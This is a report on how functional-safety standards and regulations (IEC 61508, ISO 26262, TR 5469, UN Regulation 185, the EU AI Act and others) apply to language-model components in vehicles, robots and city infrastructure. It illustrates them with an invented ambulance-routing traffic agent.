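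No instrument checks whether a message is within scope. "Hold the green at 12" and "Don't hold the green at 12" differ by one word but call for opposite actions. "Same again for 9" may be clear to an agent that handled the previous run, but meaningless after a restart. A second model could judge whether each message is within scope, but it would need assurance too. *Defining Operational Conditions* excludes neural detectors from its own method because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

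Instructions can also change what the machine does. *ARGOS* (2026) criticises hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of robot functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", because an open-ended request defines the behaviour at run time. Lifting a towel and lifting a pan of hot oil use the same function but carry very different dangers. The criticism applies less to the traffic agent, which can write only to a handful of signal functions, whatever the dispatcher types.

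Designers can also narrow the input. An ODD may list either what it permits or what it excludes, but a list of exclusions works badly for language because it permits anything its writers didn't think to exclude. The city could instead have dispatchers pick the ambulance, the start and the destination from menus. Software could then check every request, but the city would lose the free-form messages and corrections it wanted an LLM to handle. As a compromise, the LLM could fill in the form and the dispatcher could confirm it, which would add a few seconds.

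Some machines may face greater dangers than wording. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models with 66 base scenarios, found that changes in structure or vision reduced safety far more than ordinary variation in language. A robot's ODD therefore still needs limits on lighting and layout. But ordinary rewording is a milder test than an ambiguous or out-of-scope message.

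### Roles, permissions and social context

Some researchers want ODDs to also cover the people and rules around a system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) would extend the concept from vehicles to AI in general, add users as a category, and require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Approval for a model to summarise ambulance logs would then not cover using the same model to change traffic signals.

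*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an ODD with five dimensions. Three are familiar from vehicles: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. The others are governance, meaning who may authorise what, and social context, such as privacy and restricted roles. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. A corridor is dimly lit but still within the ODD, so the robot goes through it at limited speed.

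An agent inside its ODD can still be restricted, as the corridor shows. Bensalem and colleagues add an "autonomy envelope" that sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. In the invented city, the agent might change the signals directly when an experienced dispatcher asks, but only suggest a change when a trainee does. During a street parade, it might only give advice.

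Permissions are the easier part of this proposal to implement, because a login and a database can establish who sent a message. Social context is harder because it is often as vague as the word "fairly". A timetable can define rest periods, but the robot cannot learn from it that a resident is awake and distressed at two in the afternoon. The check also fails if the agent has not detected the parade. The proposal is a position paper and reports no trial. Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions and policies into checkable form as an open problem.

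Koopman and Widen also note that a system that can refuse to start outside its ODD may still be forced out of it at short notice. If the parade turns onto Harbour Road when Ambulance 7 is halfway along it, the agent can no longer decline the job, so the requirements have to state what the agent does next.

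## How safety standards grade software, and why a language model does not fit

Once the invented city has written a requirement, such as the nine-second minimum for pedestrians, it has to decide how dependable the equipment enforcing that requirement must be. Safety standards express the required dependability as an integrity level. At higher levels, an assessor expects more evidence about how engineers built the software, and engineers can supply little of that evidence for an LLM.

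### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers derive the level from the risk reduction they need. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would reach a dangerous value once in five years, and the plant can tolerate a rupture no more than once in 2,500 years. The relief system must cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to act. This failure probability of 0.002 falls within SIL 2.

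This measure suits functions that are needed at most once a year. For functions needed more often or all the time, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
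| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The cabinet at junction 12 enforces the pedestrian minimum in every signal cycle, so the right-hand column applies to it. Even at the upper limit for SIL 2, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, it would fail dangerously about once every 114 years on average.

Engineers calculate these figures from the known failure rates of sensors, relays and chips, which break at random times. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a bug gives the wrong result whenever its triggering conditions occur, until somebody changes the design. An undiscovered bug has no known failure rate, so IEC 61508 controls software by prescribing how to develop it. IEC 61508-3 lists techniques and grades each one for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". Software therefore qualifies for a SIL through the methods its developers used, and the bands in the table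 apply only to random hardware failure.

An LLM's mistakes have systematic causes but look random from outside. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that an AI component has a failure probability, which should count towards the system's budget for dangerous failures. If the traffic agent names the right junction with probability 0.98, its failure probability of 0.02 would fall within SIL 1 for a safety function that is rarely needed, but the agent works all day. With one dispatch an hour, and if every wrong junction were dangerous, it would produce 0.02 dangerous failures per hour, which is 2,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1 in continuous operation. The 0.02 also holds only for the mix of messages in the test, and it could be much higher on the night of a street parade.

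### ASILs and aviation's levels

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates a hazardous event on three scales to set its automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Severity runs from S1 to S3, where S3 means life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and grades how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly every driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where few could. An event rated zero on any scale (S0, E0 or C0) does not need an ASIL.

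The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest. A lower sum means ordinary quality management is enough. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the requirements derived from a safety goal inherit its ASIL. The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each development method.

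In the test by Feakins and colleagues, all four models changed to the left lane when the driver asked to speed up. On a busy motorway, that could kill someone (S3), and the car spends much of its time next to other traffic (E4). If most drivers could correct the lane change (C2), the three ratings add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C.

The third judgement, controllability, loses its meaning without a driver because, as Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard defines it in terms of the driver's timely reactions. A cautious analyst would assume C3, which raises the example to ASIL D. Shinde and colleagues would instead measure how reliably the vehicle hands over to its own fallback in the time available. They would also compare the fallback specified in the design with the one that tests support, since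 a manoeuvre that ends on the hard shoulder fails if a lorry is parked there.

Aviation has five design assurance levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets more objectives at the higher levels. Like the other two schemes, it relies on how developers work and does not require them to calculate a failure probability for their code.

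### What a 2018 analysis found

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 to see how many would work on machine learning. They saw two main obstacles: nobody can fully specify a task such as recognising a pedestrian, and people cannot read a neural network the way they read code. For each ASIL a, they calculated the share of methods that would remain usable:

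S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all methods m of one kind. C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if it doesn't. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends method m at ASIL a and 1 if it only recommends it. The scores are then averaged over the four ASILs.

| | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
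| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

An LLM that interprets dispatchers' messages has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but a method that fails when either is missing also fails when both are. At most 26% of verification and 52% of testing would therefore still apply.

These scores weight methods by how strongly the standard recommends them, which may differ from how many faults each would find. They also depend on how much adaptation one allows. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) report a more hopeful result from Salay and co-authors, that developers could apply or adapt 70% of the highly recommended techniques for individual software units.

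### The main software methods applied to an LLM

In 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that reviews the IEC 61508-3 techniques one by one for use with AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The review marks many techniques as "applicable", but it covers only AI components that already comply with existing standards, so an LLM needs its own assessment.

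Requirements cannot be traced through the model. TR 5469 explains that in machine learning the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so there are no separate statements to trace. Some perception tasks allow a way round this, because existing standards for person-detecting sensors break detection into measurable steps, such as a number of pixels that must return a value within a tolerance. There is no such breakdown for "understand the dispatcher". The model's behaviours are also entangled, so if the supplier retrains it on new examples to stop it confusing the General with the Children's General, its handling of messages about the bridge may change too.

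In a design review, reviewers can read the harness, the standing orders, the list of tools and the code that defines the network, but they cannot usefully inspect its billions of learned numbers. Researchers are developing ways to interpret networks, but according to TR 5469, understanding the middle layers is not enough to show that a network behaves safely, because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate the explanation.

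Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, is the most misleading of these methods. At the strictest levels, testers must run every branch and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. This is useful for conventional programs because they handle different cases in different branches. If no test reaches the branch for a pedestrian phase under nine seconds, the coverage figure shows the gap. A neural network has hardly any branches, and much the same arithmetic processes every message. One test with "Ambulance 7 to the General" may run nearly all the code, but the team would learn almost nothing about how the model handles a correction or a second ambulance. They would need to cover the range of possible messages, and nobody has a good way to measure that for free-form language.

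Engineers can adapt the requirement for predictable execution time. On dedicated hardware an LLM takes a fairly steady time per token, but reply length varies, and a hosted model adds network delays and queues. The city could cap the reply at 200 tokens. If each token takes at most 50 milliseconds, the model finishes within ten seconds. A timer could restore ordinary signal timings if the reply hasn't arrived by then. The guarantee then comes from the timer, which is conventional code that engineers can analyse.

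Configuration control still works if the city can freeze the model. The record has to cover the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, any database the agent consults and the software that runs the model. TR 5469 also recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a model change and what the team will then do. After a change to conventional software, engineers can often retest only the affected modules. But a new version of an LLM may behave differently on any message, so they would have to repeat the whole test.

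Black-box testing can also still be applied to a language model, because testers need only the inputs and outputs. For agents, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures such as the rate of unsafe actions and whether a person can interrupt the agent. It offers these as possible evidence for a functional-safety analysis and does not claim to be a safety standard.

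### Usage levels and technology classes

Since 2018, standards bodies have started to cover AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) addresses the risk from errors and inadequate outputs of AI components in road vehicles. TR 5469 covers all industries and classifies AI by its role and by how well existing methods fit it.

Before that, IEC 61508 offered little on AI beyond a discouraging entry in its table of design techniques. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads this entry as advice against using any AI at SIL 2 or above, partly because AI makes behaviour harder to predict, verify and understand. However, the entry is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which suggests that it covers only some uses of AI. Its rating, "not recommended", is also weaker than a ban, since a developer can still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. Even so,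 the reasons for the advice apply to LLMs.

TR 5469's usage levels describe what the AI does. The examples from the invented city are additions.

| Level | Role of the AI | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make decisions automatically | An LLM judges whether a pedestrian phase is long enough |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but not making its decisions | An LLM diagnoses faults in the cabinet |
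| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An LLM writes the cabinet's timing check |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not decide | An LLM writes the cabinet's fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The agent requests timings that the cabinet has to check |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An LLM on a separate network summarises last month's journeys |

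The technology classes describe how far engineers can assure the safety of the AI. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A component can contain elements from several classes. For example, the libraries that run a neural network may be Class I even if the network is not.

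One of the report's examples puts a neural network that detects pedestrians in Class II. The supporting methods include specifying the training data and having several people label the same images. A city that rents a general-purpose LLM can do neither, so its model seems to belong in Class III.

The agent's usage level depends on the hazard. For short pedestrian phases, it seems to be level C. The cabinet, not the agent, provides the safety function, but every unsafe request from the agent forces the cabinet to intervene, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. According to TR 5469, existing standards suffice at level D whatever the class, but no adequate approach is known for Class III at any other level. To argue for level D, the city would have to design the cabinet's check for continuous use, so that it holds however often the agent makes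 an unsafe request.

The agent may be the only thing that clears the road for a delayed ambulance. If the city counts clearing the road as a safety function, the agent is at level A1.

### Giving the LLM no integrity claim

The usual solution is to base the whole integrity claim on a conventional component and treat everything the AI produces as untrusted. This approach predates LLMs. *AI at work* (2021) notes that an earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI left safety-critical functions in machines to conventional devices such as light barriers, which can stop a machine when someone steps through the beam.

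*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies TR 5469 to a design for refuelling ships with hydrogen. Two machine-learning models, neither of them an LLM, estimate the size of a leak and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, regardless of the forecast. The paper tests the models on recorded releases in an open-ended channel, not on a ship.

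They classify the AI as level D. But it is meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, which would lower the demand on the safety system, so level C seems to fit at least as well. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings in this design, so a sensor fault could cause errors in both.

The approach requires the check to be independent of the agent in several respects. In the invented city, the agent must have no way to change the nine-second limit, switch off the check or overload the computer that runs it. The check must not rely on anything the agent reports, such as whether the crossing is empty. The agent must also be unable to issue the maintenance command for flashing amber, which removes the pedestrian phase. IEC 61508 treats software that combines safety and other functions as safety-related throughout, unless the design prevents the other functions from interfering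 with the safety functions. If the agent and the check shared a computer without such protection, the LLM would have to meet the check's SIL.

An independent conventional check can enforce only what its designers can state. According to TR 5469, if they set the limits too tightly, the AI imitates the limiter and brings no benefit. Limits that are too loose leave some dangers uncovered. Where a limit is not enough, as with the delayed ambulance, the city could fit the vehicle with a transmitter that triggers a green light at each junction as it approaches. The integrity claim could then be based on this conventional system, and the LLM would only clear the queues further ahead.

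### Adapting the standards or writing new ones

ISO and IEC are working on TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors, and AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers would apply it together with existing safety standards. The British standards body, BSI, describes the series as covering all types of AI unless stated otherwise, with details on machine learning, so LLMs fall within it in principle.

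None of this is in force. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists 11 April 2026 as the date when voting and comments on its committee draft closed. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and found no existing standard for putting AI into safety-critical systems. TR 5469 lists the entries on AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration as under review for future editions of IEC 61508 part 3, but gives no date or replacement wording. The entry on dynamic reconfiguration matters for models that keep learning in service.

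TS 22440 adds to the existing standards without replacing them, an approach Radlak and colleagues favour for cars. They argue that the industry has used ISO 26262 since 2011, and that a machine-learning component still has to work with other safety-related software on safety-related hardware. They also argue that a separate standard would take a long time to negotiate and might contradict the existing ones. But their proposal doesn't cover networks that steer directly from raw sensor data, and a vision-language-action model does something close to that.

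The argument for a new standard starts with the assumption in ISO 26262 that developers can specify a component completely and check each design stage against the one before. If they can't, they can complete every required document and still know little about how the system will behave. Structural coverage has the same limitation. Under UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products, developers instead make a safety case. Radlak and colleagues note that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for performance, so developers and assessors must judge how much evidence is enough.

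Salay and Czarnecki accept the criticism but still prefer to adapt ISO 26262, using partial specifications and new data requirements. This is reasonable for a carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector, but it helps a city with a rented LLM much less. A new standard would not solve the city's problem either. It could require evidence that the model understands dispatchers, but someone would still have to find a way to produce that evidence.

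## Which standards and rules apply to vehicles, aircraft, robots and city infrastructure

Most industries have their own safety standards alongside IEC 61508. These are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory. Few mention language models, but some apply anyway because they cover the complete product, whatever it contains. Others cover only the conventional equipment around the model, so a city can comply with them fully and still have no evidence about the safety of its LLM.

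The table gives the edition or stage of each technical standard as of 2025, and describes laws, UN rules and government guidance as they stood in October 2026.

| Sector | Document | What it requires | Does it cover an LLM component? | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | Development methods and hardware targets graded by ASIL | In principle, but many methods do not fit | Voluntary; accepted practice among carmakers | 2018 edition, under revision |
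| | ISO 21448 | A search for situations in which the design is inadequate | Yes, as part of a driving function | Voluntary | 2022 edition |
| | ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety work on AI components and their data | Yes, inside a vehicle | Voluntary | 2024 edition |
| | ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of a complete automated driving system | Yes, as part of the system | Voluntary | 2025 edition |
| | UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product | Yes, whatever the technology | Voluntary | Third edition, 2023 |
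| | UN Regulation 185 and the matching global technical regulation | Safety management, a safety case, several kinds of test, monitoring in service | Yes, if it takes part in driving | Binding where countries apply it | Adopted June 2026; Regulation 185 expected in force January 2027 |
| Aircraft and drones | DO-178C | Objectives that increase with the software's level | No workable route | Authorities accept it as a way to comply | 2011 edition |
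| | SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | A development process for machine learning in aviation | Aimed at simpler models | None until authorities recognise it | Draft |
| | EASA's AI guidance and proposed rules | Learning assurance and human oversight | Issue 02 of the guidance leaves LLMs for later | Guidance, with rules proposed | Consultation opened November 2025 |
| Robots and machines | ISO 13849 | Performance levels for safety-related controls | No specific route | Voluntary; helps to show compliance with EU law | 2023 edition of part 1 |
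| | ISO 10218 | Safety of industrial robots and the cells around them | Covers the robot, not the model's choices | Voluntary; helps to show compliance with EU law | 2025 edition |
| | EU Machinery Regulation | Basic safety requirements; outside assessment of some learning components | Possibly, if it performs a safety function | Binding in the EU | Applies from January 2027 |
| Infrastructure | IEC 61511 | Separate safety systems with SILs in process plants | No specific route | Voluntary; regulators treat it as good practice | 2016 edition |
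| | IEC 62443 | Security zones and security levels | Yes, as software on the network | Voluntary; often in contracts | Series with separately dated parts |
| | EN 50126 family | A safety life cycle, signalling safety case and software process for railways | No specific route | Applies largely through railway approval | Software part revised 2023 |
| | EN 12675 | Functional safety of traffic signal controllers | No, only the controller | Through purchasing and national rules | 2017 edition |
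| | NEMA TS 2 | Signal cabinets with a separate fault monitor | No, only the cabinet | Through US purchasing | In use |
| | ISO 37100 family | City vocabulary, management and indicators | No functional-safety requirements | Voluntary | In use |
| | Nine-agency guidance on AI in OT | Principles for operators | Yes, by name | Voluntary | December 2025 |
| All sectors | EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI | Yes, for some purposes | Binding in the EU | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

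### Road vehicles

Shinde and colleagues place two more specialised standards alongside ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. IEEE 2846 covers what a driving system may reasonably assume about other road users, and ISO 34502 covers scenario-based evaluation.

ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 are newer. Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 when a vehicle contains an AI component. It covers the training data as well as the finished model. ISO/TS 5083 replaced the technical report ISO/TR 4804 and covers a complete automated driving system. Both apply to a vision-language model that helps to choose a car's path. But like the city, a carmaker that licenses the model from another company can't produce evidence about training data it has never seen.

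The standards also differ in how they count risk. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require developers to add up the risks from separate hazards, while UL 4600 highly recommends it. Adding them up is important for an LLM because one weakness, such as confusing left and right, can contribute a little to dozens of hazards that might each look acceptable alone. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment as losses.

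None of these standards is a law. The closest thing to a worldwide rule is the UN requirements for fully automated driving, which governments adopted on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life, show that their test environments are credible, monitor performance on the road and fit a recorder for safety-relevant data. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

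Governments adopted the requirements in two votes, under two older treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains how the treaties differ. Under a 1958 agreement, a manufacturer whose vehicle complies in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not party to that agreement and voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation under the 1958 agreement as No. 185.

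UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the working party behind them told AFP the date was January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

The draft rules set general requirements, for example that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no quantitative performance limits, according to a law firm's analysis, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer has to define the ODD, identify the hazards and argue in a safety case that no unreasonable risk remains. Authorities can then ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session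 report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

This leaves a lot to each authority's judgement, so two authorities could disagree about whether the same evidence about a language component is enough. The working party is therefore preparing a common interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a draft of it, with a revised version due in September 2026. China's delegate told the working party that its national regulation builds on the draft but adds more detailed provisions.

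Automated-vehicle safety specialist Siddartha Khastgir calls the UN rules technology neutral in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), meaning that they do not favour or exclude any technology. A manufacturer may therefore put an LLM in the driving system, but must work out for itself which tests would justify doing so.

According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a security company's summary, the regulated driving task includes perception, decisions, planning and vehicle control but excludes the choice of destination and route. SAE's standard definition of the driving task has much the same limits. The rules would therefore cover a language model that steers the car around a burning vehicle, but not one that picks the Children's General when a passenger says "take me to the General", or one that chooses a route along a flooded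 road. They would still apply to how the car responds to the flood, because the driving system has to recognise that it is leaving its ODD.

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and Sidley reports that none of these standards yet specifically covers automated driving. The UN rules do not change US law automatically, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy their text into its own law. According to Koopman and Widen, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, uses tests that mainly concern conventional features to check compliance, and it investigates when it can link a defect to a pattern of losses. Most federal scrutiny of a robotaxi's language component would therefore come after incidents. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would give NHTSA wider authority.

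### Aircraft and drones

DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. Many of them require traceability that an LLM lacks. Aviation authorities accept the standard as one way to show compliance. An applicant can propose another, but has to convince the authority that it is as good.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write standards for American and European aviation, have been jointly developing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. It is meant for models that learn from prepared data before they enter service and then stay fixed, such as a network that recognises a runway. An LLM can also stay fixed, but a company that rents one cannot control its training data as the process requires.

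EASA is moving from guidance to rules. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. An airline could still use an LLM in the office to draft maintenance notes that qualified staff then check, but there is no established route to approval for an LLM that changes an aircraft's flight path.

For many small-drone flights in the EU's "specific" category, the authority looks at the operation more than at the software. The operator assesses who is on the ground, what other aircraft may be nearby and how likely the drone is to leave its permitted area. An LLM could choose which roof to inspect if a separate system ended the flight at the boundary of that area, but that system would not stop the LLM from flying the drone into a crane within the area.

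### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

ISO 13849 grades the safety-related parts of a machine's controls from performance level a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 2. A typical function at this level stops the robot's arm when someone opens the gate to its cell.

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the people nearby. A vision-language-action model complicates part 2 because new instructions can change the application. For example, an integrator's assessment of a cell that moves cardboard boxes depends on the robot handling boxes. If a worker can tell the robot to pick up a knife, the application changes without anyone redoing the assessment. Limits on speed and force still protect people from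 the arm, but they protect much less against the blade.

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This phrase clearly covers a model that keeps learning while in use. It may also cover a frozen model, which follows rules that no person wrote, but a manufacturer could argue that it does not because the model no longer changes. The requirement does not apply if a robot has a conventional light curtain and the model performs no safety function.

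### Plants, railways and traffic signals

In chemical plants, IEC 61511 separates the system that runs the process from the system that makes it safe. A plant may credit the ordinary control system with cutting a risk by a factor of ten at most, unless that system also meets the standard. The pressure vessel described earlier needed its risk cut by a factor of 500. With full credit for the control system, the safety system would only need to provide the remaining factor of 50, which lowers its target from SIL 2 to SIL 1. To claim that credit with an LLM running the process, the plant would need evidence that the control system prevents nine in ten dangerous pressure rises. It could hardly claim the credit for rises caused by the LLM's mistakes.

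IEC 62443 covers protecting a plant's network from attacks. Engineers divide the network into zones, control the connections between them and choose one of four security levels based on how capable an attacker they want to withstand. The standard treats an LLM on the network like any other software. The security levels don't measure whether the model understands genuine messages, so a plant can reach the highest level even if its agent often misunderstands operators.

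The EN 50126 family covers the railway life cycle, with companion standards for the signalling safety case and for software. On railways, a strong conventional safety system can limit the harm from an LLM's mistakes. The interlocking, which controls points and signals, prevents two conflicting routes from being set, whoever requests them. An LLM that helped to replan the timetable after a breakdown could cause long delays, but the interlocking would still keep the trains apart. An LLM that relayed spoken instructions to drivers during a signal failure would be more dangerous, because staff then work partly without the interlocking.

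Traffic signals have a smaller version of the same protection. EN 12675 sets the European functional-safety requirements for signal controllers. In the United States, a NEMA TS 2 cabinet has a separate monitor that checks the lamp circuits and switches the junction to flashing signals if conflicting flows get green together. This addresses the first hazard on the invented city's list. It does little for the third, an ambulance with no clear route, because lamp voltages carry no information about ambulances. Neither standard covers the central software that decides which timings to request.

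The ISO 37100 family of standards on sustainable and smart communities contains definitions, management advice and indicators. One indicator in ISO 37120, for example, is transport deaths per 100,000 people, which a council can use to see whether its roads are getting more dangerous. But the family sets no integrity levels and no requirements for a signal controller or an AI agent, so calling a traffic system "smart-city compliant" gives no information about its functional safety.

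### The nine agencies' advice on LLMs

Nine agencies, including CISA, wrote in their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They mean physical, functional safety, and their examples of OT that can hurt people include systems that automate traffic flow.

The agencies give this advice because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and because it can mislead an operator by inventing a plausible answer. They also warn that closer links between automated actions can let one failure spread, and that behaviour may change over time. They cite no failure rates or experiments, so the advice rests on their experience and judgement.

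The guidance does not rule out AI elsewhere in a plant, but it tells operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they still choose AI, they should test it away from the live system, then with real hardware in the loop, and make sure they can return to conventional automation or manual control. They should limit active control by AI without a person involved. CISA and its partners also suggest contract terms that let the operator switch AI features off and require the supplier to report signs that the AI can give improper advice. The invented city could include both terms in its contract with its LLM supplier.

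The document states that it imposes no requirements. It also acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and the three it recommends all cover cybersecurity. An operator who follows all of its advice still has no accepted method for showing that an AI component is safe enough.

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. The request for comments does not require water companies or traffic departments to do anything.

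### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding and applies to AI according to its intended use. Annex III, one of the Act's lists of high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, and design it so that people can oversee it and so that it is suitably accurate, robust and secure. The Act doesn't set an integrity level or a maximum failure rate for any of these duties.

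The duties have not started. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to a European Parliament summary, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), by the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example for the December 2027 date.

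The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes part of the delay to the late arrival of national arrangements for assessment and of technical standards that would help companies comply. A provider that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to do so without those standards.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. According to its preamble, an AI system performs a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if the provider intends it only for performance, efficiency, convenience or automation. The classification can therefore depend on how the provider markets the system. If a company sells a traffic agent as a way to get ambulances through faster, the purpose is to protect patients, but if it sells the same software as a way to shorten queues, the purpose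 is efficiency, even though a wrong timing plan is just as dangerous.

A provider should be careful with that argument. The preamble guides interpretation but is not a rule, and the 2024 definition also included components whose failure endangers people. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates a new article on safety components to 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for traffic systems begin, so a city whose system goes live between those dates would be unwise to count on the narrower reading.

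The Act treats vehicles differently. Its Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment, the Act's own duties can apply directly. Section B contains the laws on vehicles, aircraft and railways, and the Omnibus has moved machinery there too, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. According to the preamble, AI in Section B products is, for most purposes, not directly subject to the Act. The sector laws are to include matching requirements "in due course". Until they do, fewer explicit AI duties apply to an LLM in a robotaxi or a factory robot than to one in a traffic control centre.

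This arrangement is defensible because vehicle and aviation authorities already know the products they regulate, and two sets of paperwork for one braking system would not obviously make it safer. Its weakness is that carmakers and robot makers can add language models now, while the matching requirements have no firm date.

The Omnibus may also lead to better evidence, because it lets member states permit real-world testing of high-risk AI in Section B products under a national framework that protects the public. Such trials are still rare in the transport research that Sabir and colleagues reviewed.

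### One ambulance run under several regimes

Suppose the invented city is in the EU and its agent goes live in 2028, when robotaxis also use Harbour Road. A dispatcher asks for a clear route for Ambulance 7. The agent lengthens the green lights and sends the robotaxi company a request to keep its cars away, and a language model at the company reroutes them.

| Step | What applies | What nobody has to show |
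|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the message and picks the junctions | The AI Act, if the agent is a safety component | A failure rate for misread messages |
| The agent sends new timings to the cabinets | IEC 62443 for the connection, EN 12675 for the controllers | That the timings help the ambulance |
| The company's model reroutes the robotaxis | Little, because route choice lies outside the driving task | That the cars do not block another ambulance |
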